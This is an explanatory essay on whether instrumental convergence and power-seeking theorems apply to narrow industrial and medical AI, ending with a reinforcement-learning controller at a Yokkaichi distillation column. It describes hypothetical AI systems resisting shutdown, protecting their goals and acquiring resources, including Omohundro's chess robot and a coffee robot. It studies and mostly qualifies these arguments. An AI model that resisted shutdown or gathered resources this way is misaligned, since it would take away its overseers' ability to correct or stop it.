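# Do instrumental convergence arguments apply to narrow AI in manufacturing and medicine?

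## What does the instrumental convergence argument assume about a system?

Instrumental convergence is the claim that a wide range of final goals make the same subgoals useful, especially continued operation, resources and unchanged goals. A final goal is one that an agent values for its own sake, while an instrumental subgoal is one it pursues because it helps achieve another goal. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) mentions tax returns in passing as an everyday example. Hardly anyone cares about a completed return for its own sake, but people with very different plans file one because the trouble from not filing would interfere with most plans.

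Researchers in AI safety developed the claim with very capable, general-purpose agents in mind. Most of the AI in factories and hospitals has had a narrower purpose. Process controllers set the valves, heaters and pumps of a chemical plant, and factory robots weld, pick and pack. Diagnostic models estimate from a scan or a blood test how likely a disease is. Treatment devices such as automated insulin pumps act on the patient's body, and schedulers assign jobs to machines or operations to theatres. These systems are typically narrow AI, meaning that they do one task or a small family of tasks, with fixed inputs and outputs. The research collection *Artificial General Intelligence* used the term in much the same way, for programs that carry out specific tasks such as playing chess, diagnosing diseases or driving.

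Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, complains that the contrast between narrow and general AI makes it easy to confuse a system's ability to learn tasks with its ability to perform them. A controller produced by a very general learning method is still narrow if it can only set three valves.

### The chess robot

In a conference talk in March 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro illustrated the argument with a chess-playing robot, a machine few people would think dangerous. The published transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), defines an intelligent system as one that attempts to accomplish a goal by taking the actions in the world most likely to accomplish it. The goal and the internal design can be anything. Suppose the robot's goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. It can't win games while switched off, so any plan that ends with it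 switched off gets a very low score, and a robot that chooses by score will act to prevent being switched off.

The same calculation applies to changes in the robot's goal. In Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), someone tries to add checkers to the robot's utility function, the numerical measure by which it ranks outcomes. A robot that also plays checkers plays less chess, so the change scores lower on its current utility function. More computing power would improve the robot's play, and money would buy chess books and tutors. Because the utility function counts only chess, injuring the roboticist or stealing from a bank does not count against a plan. Omohundro calls the resulting tendencies drives and expects systems to act on them unless something explicitly contradicts them.

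Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, later reduced the self-protection part of the argument to a single if-then statement about a chess robot and its off switch. The statement is hard to fault, but it leaves out what the robot can represent, foresee and do, which are the points in doubt for narrow AI.

The standard form of the thesis comes from Bostrom, who argues that having certain things "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The candidates are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, observes that many if not all of these fit under the heading of power, roughly the ability to achieve a wide range of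 goals from a given position.

Bostrom offers the thesis as a way to predict what agents will do when nobody knows their final goals in detail. He also lists a more direct method. If designers have succeeded in giving a system a particular goal, we can predict that it will pursue that goal. Engineers can usually use this method for a plant controller, because they wrote its objective and can read it. What most goals would favor then matters less than whether this objective favors staying on or acquiring more resources, given the controller's few options.

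### From useful to pursued

Bostrom's formulation joins two claims with the word "implying". Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates them and adds a stronger one. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that the agents would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

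Goal Pursuit does not follow from Goal Realization, because agents usually have several goals and will not sacrifice all the others to one. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, out of regard for other people, fairness and the law. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes the same point about self-preservation. Even if self-preservation helps with one goal, we can't conclude that an agent with several goals will pursue it unless we know what the others are and how much each goal weighs. Inferring Goal Pursuit from Goal Realization also assumes that the system is well described as having goals and optimizing them, a difficulty that Thorstad notes but sets aside. *AI prediction case study 5* makes a related distinction about Omohundro's version of the argument. It finds strong evidence that an AI design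 could end up with the drives Omohundro describes, but treats the claim that a generic design very likely would as a separate one.

Showing that a system would seek power does not show how strongly it would seek it. Most people seek some money, few rob banks for it, and very few seek control over humanity, so a mild tendency is poor evidence for an extreme one. Several mathematical theorems on power-seeking are meant to supply part of the missing support. Tarsney defends a version of convergence but says the argument for catastrophe needs two further premises: that developers could not be very confident of having trained the tendency out before deployment, and that a superhuman agent that valued power would be catastrophically dangerous. Tarsney also finds that convergence often fails to predict what an agent will choose, because options cannot always be ranked by power until we know something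 about the agent's goals.

Thorstad's bank example is less reassuring about narrow systems than about people, because the restraint in it comes from having many values. Like Omohundro's chess robot, a scheduler that minimizes a single number does not take fairness or the law into account. If it does not grab resources, the reason must be what it represents, what it can do, or how far ahead the effects of its choices count. The question about plants and hospitals also does not depend on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. A scheduler that booked spare operating theatres to protect its own score would be a case of Goal Pursuit that was costly for the hospital but no threat to humanity.

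### Incentive and pursuit

Saying that a system "has reason" to acquire something can mean two things. One is that the task creates an incentive, so some action would raise the system's score on its objective, whether or not the system takes it. The other is pursuit, where the system takes the action because of what the action gains.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a test for that "because". Suppose Alice waters her plants and they grow. If the plants were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she intends them to grow. In general, an agent takes action *a* in order to bring about an outcome if some other action *a′* becomes just as good for the agent once *a′* is guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. When an action has several purposes, the paper applies the test to sets of outcomes and takes the smallest set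 that passes.

The test distinguishes means from side effects. Ward and colleagues imagine a robot that, to fetch coffee, acquires beans, works the espresso machine and resists anyone who tries to switch it off. If the robot were guaranteed to stay on, it could drop the resistance from its plan, so the resistance is an instrumental subgoal. They also imagine a robotic surgeon that operates on a patient who would certainly die without surgery, and the patient dies anyway. Even if the death were guaranteed without surgery, withholding surgery would not be just as good for the robot, so the death was not part of its aim.

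An outcome is a means in this sense only if the agent can influence it and it influences the agent's utility. Ward and colleagues prove that these conditions are also the graphical criteria for an instrumental control incentive, an earlier formal notion of an incentive to control something for the sake of the objective. An engineer can therefore look for incentives in a causal diagram of the task before switching the system on. Finding out whether the system pursues an outcome takes more work. Suppose a factory scheduler leaves one machine idle every afternoon. To test whether it does so to hold capacity in reserve, an engineer could guarantee the spare capacity by other means and see whether the scheduler starts using the machine in the afternoon.

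### Planning, and knowing what there is to plan for

Agentic planning is one of two requirements that Carlsmith says a system must meet before power becomes relevant to its behavior. It means using models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Any algorithm counts if it is close enough to model-based choice that treating it as such gives accurate predictions. MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game and uses it to plan its moves, qualifies. Thermostats, forest fires and balls rolling downhill each tend towards a certain outcome, but they don't plan in this sense.

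A system has strategic awareness if the models it plans with are broad and accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power. Carlsmith gauges this by asking whether the system could predict, about as well as a person, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and whether it would use those models in planning. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, plans but lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game board. Carlsmith thought that the self-driving cars of 2021 lacked it too. Carlsmith's version of instrumental convergence covers only systems that plan, have strategic awareness and advanced capabilities, and pursue problematic objectives, so it does not apply to most narrow AI.

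*The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, bases its objection to Omohundro's chess robot on a similar limit. It argues that programmers define the space a chess program searches, and that the program's goal has no meaning outside that space. On this view, more computing power yields better chess and never a move against the roboticist. The post concedes that the argument doesn't cover a program with options beyond the game, such as an armed drone that has learned chess. This makes the disagreement smaller than it looks, because Omohundro's robot represents its own plug and the person who may pull it, while a chess program represents only the board and pieces. A factory's engineers can check which kind of machine they have.

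Carlsmith also considers a system that has the broad model but does not use it to seek power. The example starts with an AI that runs an electrical grid and should supply two towns, but whose flawed objective leads it to supply only one of them in certain storms. People in the other town may be seriously harmed, yet the AI does not hack into extra computers to improve its calculations or resist its removal. Carlsmith then imagines a strategically aware version that does not consider plans for gaining power, perhaps because training strengthened search habits that steer away from them. Such planning would be "limited or 'pruned'", and Carlsmith suspects that it would be delicate to achieve, since the system would have to keep skipping over something useful that it could recognize using its model. This worry applies to a broad model with a restricted search, whereas the designers of a conventional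 plant controller never put such plans into its model or list of options.

### The five conditions

These premises yield five conditions that a system must meet before the argument applies to it. None of the sources lists these conditions, which are compiled here to judge narrow systems.

| Condition | Test | A system that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice by consequences | Does the system, or the training that shaped it, select actions by what they lead to? | A thermostat, which turns the heating on below a set temperature |
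| A wide enough model | Does the system represent its own operation, its resources or the people who control it? | AlphaGo, whose models cover only the board |
| Actions that reach far enough | Can its outputs change any of those things? | A dose calculator that shows one number for a pharmacist to accept or reject |
| A long enough horizon | Do the later benefits of staying on or gaining resources count in its choices or its training? | A picking arm that scores each grasp by itself |
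| A net gain under the objective | After costs, would the subgoal raise the score? | A scheduler that has already found the best possible timetable, so that more computing time adds nothing |

The condition that a system chooses actions by their consequences comes from Omohundro's definition of an intelligent system and from Carlsmith's agentic planning. The condition that it has a model is a smaller-scale version of strategic awareness. Omohundro requires only some ability to model the future effects of actions and reason about them. For the argument to apply, it would be enough for a narrow system to represent the one resource or off switch in question, without understanding power over humanity.

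Reach has to be a separate condition because a system can plan without it. Carlsmith counts even a system that can only answer questions as a possible agent. Omohundro's robot, by contrast, can break into computers and gain access to banks, and those abilities are much of what makes the example alarming.

The horizon is how far ahead an action's consequences count in the system's choice or training. Bostrom begins the case for self-preservation by supposing that the agent has a final goal "that extends some way into the future". Without such a goal, the agent would not benefit from still existing later. The horizon is separate from how long a machine runs, since a controller can operate for twenty years with a horizon of only a few minutes.

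Bostrom is more careful about net gain than the usual summaries of the thesis suggest. Better technology takes resources to obtain and effort to learn, so agents that can't easily acquire resources may not find it worthwhile, and an agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence. But a modest goal does not by itself guarantee that an agent will stop acquiring resources. An agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep gathering resources to recheck the count, as long as each check added a little certainty and no alternative had higher expected utility. The example assumes an agent that keeps maximizing after the job is done and loses nothing by the extra effort. A scheduler that stops when it returns a timetable does not fit this description. Because each check adds less certainty than the last, even a small penalty for using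 resources would eventually outweigh the gain.

A system can meet the conditions for one subgoal and fail them for another. A hospital scheduler may represent theatre hours in detail but have no representation of its own off switch, so any conclusion about whether the argument applies has to specify the subgoal as well as the system. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, similarly say that resources and continued operation could acquire instrumental value, depending on the system and its constraints. Their conditions for an existential catastrophe through autonomous AI include capability, autonomy, access, persistence and strategic competence. These overlap with the five conditions, but they concern a far larger outcome than a factory or a hospital ward is likely to produce.

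### Training in place of planning

A system can meet the conditions without making an explicit plan. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AIs to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with blocks and ramps they could move and lock in place. The hiders earned reward for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them, and neither side earned anything for handling the objects. The hiders still learned to shut the seekers out with blocks. The seekers learned to get in with a ramp, and the hiders then learned to take the ramp first and lock it inside their room. In another version, the seekers learned to "surf" on boxes, and the hiders responded by locking every box and ramp.

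Carlsmith leaves open how much these players planned, and the outcome does not depend on it. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward summed over time. Behavior that happened to secure a ramp brought more reward, so training made it more frequent, and the finished system only had to carry out what it had learned. The tests for such a system therefore apply to its training, including what the environment contained, what the system's actions could change there, and how far ahead reward counted. A controller that learned in a simulator without an off switch, for example, never earned reward for keeping people away from one. Controlling the ramps was also a task-bound subgoal, useful for the task at hand, so it is not evidence that the same players would collect resources in a different setting.

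A system can keep a learned behavior after it stops being useful. Thorstad cites an agent that learned to open chests with keys and also acquired the goal of collecting keys. In environments full of keys, it gathered them and ignored the chests. Thorstad doubts that such cases reveal much about advanced systems, because those systems meet a broad range of situations in training and can grasp what a task is for, while many of the examples rely on very simple systems. Many narrow controllers and robots are also very simple, so these reasons for doubt don't apply to them.

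## Do the mathematical results on power-seeking cover a machine with one fixed task?

Several theorems are meant to show that, for most goals, an agent does best to stay in operation and keep its options open. If that held for a plant controller, an engineer would not need to check the five conditions before expecting it to avoid shutdown. Whether it holds depends on what "most goals" means in the proofs and what they imply about a machine whose goal is already fixed.

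### States, rewards and power

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) uses a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choice. The model has a finite set of states, such as "full production" or "stopped". In each state the agent picks an action, which determines the next state or the odds of each possible next state. Each state has a reward, a number the agent receives for every step it spends there. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state.

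The discount rate γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, determines how much future rewards count. A reward *t* steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as the same reward now. At γ = 0.5, a reward ten steps ahead counts about a thousandth as much as an immediate one, and at γ = 0.99 it counts about 90% as much.

Turner and colleagues calculate a policy's value by adding up its discounted visits to each state, multiplying each total by that state's reward and summing the results. The policy with the highest sum is optimal for those rewards. A state gives the agent more options if it allows more patterns of visits. A state that the agent can never leave allows only one pattern.

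Turner and colleagues measure an agent's power in a given state by averaging over reward functions:

Power(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [*V*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V* is the value of the best policy from state *s* under the reward function *R*. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. If the agent can either stay where it is or move permanently to one other state, its power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

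The result depends on which reward functions go into the average. Turner and colleagues point out that if the only reward function in the average rewards being in the shutdown state, then the shutdown state has the most power. So for a machine with one known objective, the formula measures how well the machine can achieve that objective from a given state, and being stopped can score higher than running.

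### Stopped or running

Suppose a controller has two actions at start-up. One leads to a permanent "stopped" state. The other leads to a running region, where the controller settles permanently into one of three end states: full rate, half rate, or standby (pumps turning but no product coming out).

There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 3, 2, 1 and 0 to the four permanent states. With γ close to 1, almost all the discounted reward comes from the final state, so the best policy leads to the state with reward 3. That state is "stopped" in six of the assignments and one of the three end states in the other 18, so running is best in three quarters of the cases.

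Turner and colleagues define "most reward functions" by taking a reward function, listing every version made by shuffling its rewards among the states, and counting the versions that favor each outcome. For agents that maximize their long-run average reward, they prove that the versions favoring any single permanent state can't outnumber those favoring all the other places where the agent could end up. The proof exchanges the rewards of two states. If stopping is best in one version, exchanging the rewards of "stopped" and "full rate" produces a version in which running at full rate is best, so the versions that favor stopping can't outnumber those that favor running. In this example, the same swap works with "half rate" and with "standby". Each version that favors stopping therefore has three partners that favor another state, which gives the three quarters.

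The count depends on the controller's planning horizon. At γ = 0 the controller looks only one step ahead, so it compares the reward of "stopped" with that of the entrance to the running region. If the entrance's reward is shuffled too, each of these two states has the higher reward half the time.

The count treats stopping like any other state. In three quarters of the orders, the controller doesn't end up at full rate either, because each of the four states has the highest reward in only a quarter of them. Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a robot that might idle in the center of a room. Optimal robots tend not to stay on that particular spot, but they may well pass through it. Shutdown is different only because the robot can't leave it, so a robot that does better elsewhere has to avoid it altogether.

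An action that leads to less power can be the best choice for more reward functions. Turner and colleagues construct a small environment in which one move leads to a power of 3/4 and another to a power of 2/3. When rewards are random, the move to the state with less power is best two thirds of the time.

### What changes when the engineer fixes the reward

An engineer chooses one of the 24 orders to suit the task, not at random. For normal operation, the rewards might be 3 for full rate, 2 for half rate, 1 for stopped and 0 for standby, which burns energy and makes nothing. The best policy is then to run. For use after a leak, the engineer might write a second objective that assigns 3 to stopped, 2 to standby, 1 to half rate and 0 to full rate, which makes stopping the best policy. Both objectives use the same four rewards in a different order, so both belong to the same set of 24 and the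 count is 18 to 6 for each. Anyone who reads the objectives can predict both choices, but can't use the count to tell the two cases apart.

Turner and colleagues note that their results apply to individual reward functions as well as to distributions over them. That is true, but the theorem describes the set of reshufflings of an individual function and does not determine which action the function itself favors. They also acknowledge that weighting every reshuffling equally is a choice, since some may be likelier than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward. They worry that rewards without bad incentives may be hard to find. This is not a problem in a model with four end states, because the engineer can list all 24 ways to order them.

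The written objective can still be wrong. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) describes a robotic factory assistant that breaks expensive equipment because of a mistake in its reward, before the designers can correct it. The robot can cause this damage without gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The count would matter again only if mistakes were equally likely to produce any reshuffling of the objective. But a forgotten penalty or a wrong weight changes the objective in a particular direction, and an engineer can ask whether that change favors staying on.

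If we remove "stopped" from the controller's model, three end states remain. Each is best in a third of the possible orders, and the controller runs in every case. The theorem compares two sets of end states, and this model now has only one of them. Operators can still cut the power, but a controller that plans with this model doesn't represent that event, so it can't prefer plans that prevent it. For a controller that learned by trial and error, the same holds only if its training contained no shutdowns.

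### Thorstad's objections

One of Thorstad's three objections to the theorems is that they support a different premise from the one the case for catastrophe needs. Results about shutdown help to show that an agent already trying to disempower humanity would resist its operators, but they don't show that agents would try to disempower anyone. To fill this gap, Turner and colleagues conjecture that when there is little discounting, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Thorstad replies that power in their sense is only a good position from which to pursue one's goals, and that an agent that wanted to save the whales would seek it too.

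Only part of this objection applies to factories and hospitals. Resisting shutdown would be a serious fault in a controller even if the controller did not seek power over humanity. But the claim that a system that avoids shutdown will also acquire resources is as unproven for a factory scheduler as for a superintelligence.

Another objection concerns how modelers divide the world into states. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep. The agent can move freely within it but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that entering it is best for most reward functions. Defenders of the theorem could accept this, but then giving agents a Dreamland would be an easy fix for the danger. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would see that all these states are much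 alike and value them alike, but then they have given up counting states, which the argument that agents avoid shutdown depends on.

The stopped-or-running example has the same weakness. If the model splits "stopped" into four states that differ only in where the valves come to rest, there are seven permanent states. If their rewards are all different, stopping is best in four sevenths of the orders, even though the plant is the same. Knowledge of what the agent cares about could justify separating only the states it might care to tell apart, and a running plant arguably has more of those than a stopped one. But anyone who knows what a plant controller cares about can use that knowledge directly instead of counting states.

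Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on its own values, not on reshuffled versions, or permutations, of them. The number of permutations would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them, so that its willingness to shut down was a matter of luck. Thorstad doubts this and compares the agent to a person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. That person could not easily have had the two values reversed. Adding blackmail and murder to the person's options creates many more permutations that favor crime, but it hardly makes the person more likely to become a criminal.

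### Permutations as settings of a training process

The best reply to this last objection gives the permutations a concrete meaning. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) covers any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and produces a choice. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if some permutation turns every setting that leads to A into a setting that leads to B. If *n* permutations do this and never produce the same setting twice, then at least *n* settings lead to B for each one that leads to A.

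Their example is the video game Pac-Man, reduced to three outcomes in which the player dies, reaches a cherry or reaches an apple. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways, and death is best in two of them and survival in four. A decision procedure can be retargetable without being optimal. Examples are a procedure that picks an outcome at random and one that reads a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only on a 1. A "stubborn" procedure, which chooses death whatever its setting, is not retargetable.

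This extends the theory well beyond the original theorems, which covered only optimal policies in finite models. It also partly answers Thorstad, because the permutations are now instructions that developers could give to the same training process. Turner and Tadepalli use "retargetable" to describe the training process and "power-seeking" to describe the policy it produces. Turner adds in his dissertation that the share of settings that lead to power-seeking grows with the amount of power at stake.

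A company that sells a general method for training controllers has a retargetable process, and most of the targets its customers could choose may well favor running over stopping. The controller in a particular plant is one product of that process. If nobody can retarget it any more, its choice between running and stopping depends on the one target it has, not on what most targets favor. Even for the company, counting possible targets is only a rough guide to how often its controllers will favor running, since customers do not choose targets at random.

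Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, respond to the complaint that the original model leaves out training. Instead of all reshufflings, they consider the goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training, and they assume that the agent learns one of these. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation where it can choose whether to shut down.

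This result comes closer than the others to covering some narrow systems. If a learned controller never encountered the stopped state in training, its training fits a goal that ranks stopping above full production as well as one that ranks it below, so its designers can't tell from the reward which goal it learned. This ambiguity doesn't arise for a controller that calculates its actions from a written objective, because the objective gives a value to every state in the controller's model.

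### What random goals do and do not predict

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* considers a superintelligent agent whose desires are randomly sampled from all possible desires. In a one-off choice between two acts, the desires are equally likely to favor either. With three or more acts, the desires are more likely to favor those that leave less to chance. This is because a gamble's value averages over many outcomes and so tends to lie near the middle, while an act with a nearly certain result is more often the best or the worst option. In Gallow's example with three acts, the chances of being favored are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

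Gallow finds two more biases in sequences of choices. The agent leans towards options that leave it more choices later and, in many situations, towards keeping its present desires. There is no general bias towards survival, resources, better technology or greater intelligence. The biases that do exist don't guarantee that the agent will choose a particular act. If the agent can also care about which act it performs, each of three available acts has at least a 25% chance of being chosen, and an act can be more likely than each alternative but still unlikely.

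The stopped-or-running example fits the bias towards later choices, since running leaves three options open and stopping leaves none. But this bias can also work against survival. Suppose an agent can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Only one plan takes the safe option immediately, and all the others begin with a round of roulette. So, other things being equal, an agent with random desires is more likely to play.

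For a machine with a known task, it matters more that Gallow grants only for the sake of argument that the system has desires and that they are random. Gallow calls it a fair concern that an agent trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than any of the countless other things it could want. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent wants only to deliver a quart of milk from the store as soon as possible. Gathering resources or improving its own mind would delay the delivery, so it has a reason not to do either. A picking robot with a delivery deadline would be in much the same position.

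Tarsney also begins with random goals but finds more support for convergence. One option gives an agent more power than another if it lets the agent bring about everything the other would, and more. An agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the more powerful option. If that option widens the possibilities in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and may give something up or take some risk to get it. Survival usually counts as more power, because a surviving agent can do nothing and leave the world much as it would have been if the agent had not survived.

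Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power could predict what random agents tend to choose. For example, suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes and has two options. "Exclude" lets it rule out one outcome of its choice, leaving equal odds of the other three. "Boost" lets it raise one outcome of its choice to a probability of 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is content with every outcome but one (utilities 1, 1, 1 and 0) expects a utility of 1 from "exclude" and 5/6 from "boost". An agent that cares about a single outcome (1, 0, 0 and 0) expects 1/3 from "exclude" and 1/2 from "boost". Similarly, a plant manager who must avoid one hazard and another who must meet one specification would disagree about which of two upgrades gave them more control.

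Tarsney argues that convergence predicts best when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, meaning that it could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power is attractive under nearly every goal. The controller in the stopped-or-running model already has absolute power over its four permanent outcomes, because it can reach any of them. It cannot gain more power inside the model, and every action it takes gives some up. Tarsney's strongest case would apply only if the machine's model and actions grew to cover outcomes that it does not yet control. Tarsney also does not claim that the goals of real systems are anything like random.

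### Reading the incentive from the objective

Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that if promoting a goal means making its achievement more likely, an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some other action. Acquiring extreme resources rather than none would help with almost any goal, but acquiring extreme resources rather than moderate ones often would not. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner store is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million.

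When a machine has a known objective and a short list of actions, an engineer can compare how each action affects a shutdown. For example, the objective for normal operation gives a reward of 3 per step at full rate and 1 when stopped. If an operator is about to stop the plant for good, and the controller can only set three valves that have no effect on the stop, it has no incentive to prevent the stop, however long its horizon. Turner and colleagues attach a similar condition to their warning that optimal agents would generally prevent deactivation "if physically possible".

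Suppose instead that the controller could block the stop but would lose 50 units of reward by doing so. Staying at full rate earns 2 extra units per step, or 2/(1 − γ) in total after discounting. That total is 200 units at γ = 0.99, so the controller would gain by blocking, but only 20 units at γ = 0.9, so it would lose by blocking. Under the objective for use after a leak, the controller would lose 3 units for every step at full rate, so it would have no reason to block the stop even if blocking didn't reduce its reward.

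## Do the optimizers that run industrial processes plan in the way the argument requires?

The simplest controllers in a chemical plant have no explicit objective. A feedback controller compares a measurement, such as the level in a tank, with a target value, called the set point, and moves a valve to shrink the difference. The usual kind, a PID (proportional, integral and derivative) controller, sets the valve by adding three terms, which are proportional to the present error, the error accumulated so far, and how fast the error is changing. An engineer tunes the weight of each term. A PID controller never compares possible futures, so, like a thermostat, it fails the condition that a system choose actions by their consequences. This excludes a large share of industrial control. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues report in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process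 Systems Engineering* (2025) that PID controllers dominate the basic layer that holds temperatures, levels and pressures at their set points.

### How model predictive control works

Model predictive control does compare possible futures. It simulates a process a short way ahead, picks the best sequence of inputs within limits, applies the first input and starts again. Chemical plants use it, and so do some automated insulin pumps. In a plant, it often sits above the PID loops. Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of plant control systems, describes this arrangement under the broader name of advanced process control, in which a mathematical model predicts how the process will respond and the PID loops receive their set points from it in real time.

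Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, set out the problem that the controller solves at every step. Slightly simplified, it is:

Choose *u*₀, …, *u*ₙ₋₁ to minimize ℓ(*x*₀, *u*₀) + … + ℓ(*x*ₙ₋₁, *u*ₙ₋₁) + *F*(*x*ₙ)

subject to *x*₀ = *s*, *x*ₖ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ₖ, *u*ₖ) and *h*(*x*ₖ, *u*ₖ) ≥ 0

Here *s* is the present state of the process: the levels, temperatures and concentrations that the controller measures or estimates. The inputs *u* are the settings it controls, such as valve positions. The model *f* predicts the next state from a state and an input, so each candidate sequence of *n* inputs gives a predicted trajectory. The cost function ℓ assigns a number to each step of that trajectory. In the tracking version, the cost is usually the distance from a target. In the economic version, it is something the company cares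 about directly, such as energy use, yield or money. The limits *h* rule out trajectories that would overfill a vessel or open a valve beyond its range. The final cost *F* estimates the cost of everything after the last simulated step.

The solution is a sequence of inputs, but the controller applies only the first one. It then measures the new state and solves the problem again. If rain has cooled the equipment more than the model predicted, the next plan starts from the real temperature.

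Sometimes no sequence satisfies every limit, and the controller would then have no answer. Engineers often avoid this by replacing strict limits with penalties for violating them. Reiter and colleagues note that a high enough penalty of the right kind still guarantees compliance whenever compliance is possible. If the penalty is too low, the controller can violate the limit in exchange for gains on its other objectives.

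### A reserve in a tank

Suppose a tank supplies water to a process. The tank starts empty, the pump can add at most 2 units per step, and the process needs 1 unit in the first step and 3 in the second. Each unit pumped adds a penalty of 1, and each unit of unmet demand adds a penalty of 10. The state is the water level, the input is the inflow, and the model computes the next level by adding the inflow to the current level and subtracting the demand.

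A controller that looks one step ahead accounts only for the first step's demand of 1 unit. Pumping 1 unit costs less than pumping 2, so it pumps 1 and leaves the tank empty. In the second step it pumps the maximum of 2 units and runs short by 1. A controller that looks two steps ahead pumps 2 units in the first step and keeps the spare one in the tank.

| Planner | Inflow, step 1 | Level after step 1 | Inflow, step 2 | Shortage | Total cost |
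|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 13 |
| Two steps ahead | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Storing the unit is an instrumental subgoal. The cost function doesn't reward water in the tank, and the controller stores it only for use in the second step. The test that Ward and colleagues propose gives the same result. If the tank were guaranteed to hold 1 unit at the start of the second step, pumping 1 unit in the first step would bring the total cost down to 3, and the controller would drop the extra inflow. So ordinary industrial software can pursue a resource even if no one programmed it to prefer reserves.

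Uncertainty can strengthen the incentive. Suppose the second demand is 3 with probability *p* and 2 otherwise. Storing the unit has an expected cost of 3 + *p*, and not storing it has an expected cost of 3 + 10*p*, so even a small chance of the higher demand makes storing it the better choice. If holding a unit in the tank costs 0.5, storing it lowers the expected cost only when *p* is above about 6%. The incentive also disappears if the pump can deliver 3 units per step, because the controller can then meet the second demand directly.

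A longer horizon could justify a larger reserve, up to the capacity of the tank. But this controller would not acquire a second tank however long the horizon, because its model contains only one tank and it can adjust only the inflow.

How far ahead consequences count depends on the final cost *F* as well as the number of simulated steps. The second step costs at least 12 from an empty tank and 2 from a tank that holds 1 unit. If an engineer gives the one-step controller these two numbers as its final cost, pumping 1 unit scores 1 + 12 = 13 and pumping 2 scores 2 + 2 = 4, so this controller stores the unit as well. Reiter and colleagues say that a good estimate of the remaining cost allows a shorter simulation, though many engineers simulate further ahead and set *F* to zero.

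### The distillation column at Yokkaichi

Some processes can't be automated with either PID or advanced process control. At a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, the chemical company JSR used a distillation column to separate butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. (ENEOS Materials has owned the business since April 2022.) Two valves had to keep the column's liquid level steady while the column used as much waste heat as possible in place of fresh steam, and changes in the weather kept upsetting the balance. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, the plant's staff recall that they had tried and failed to automate the valves. Operators adjusted them by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by Yokogawa.

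In August 2020, JSR and Yokogawa began a project to control the two valves by reinforcement learning. They built a simulator of the process from design information and plant data. They trained the controller in it using Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming, an algorithm Yokogawa had developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. Engineers then checked the controller against live data and past operating data, including periods when problems had occurred. They went back to training if they found its behavior hard to explain or its energy benefit unclear. For six months the controller only made recommendations. Operators reviewed them and typed the ones they accepted into the plant's control system.

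On January 17, 2022, the companies let the controller move the valves itself. It ran for 35 days, and Yokogawa reported that all the product met the required standard. Several times during the run, operators phoned a colleague to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. A more stable version took over in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown. Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant had formally adopted the controller after almost a year of tests, during which outside temperatures varied by about 40°C. The controller had used about 40% less steam than manual control to maintain the liquid level. By 2026 it had been in routine use for more than four years, through regular shutdowns.

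The companies that developed and used the controller reported all these figures, and they have an interest in its success. The steam saving is also relative to operators working by hand, so it does not show how the controller would compare with a better model-based one.

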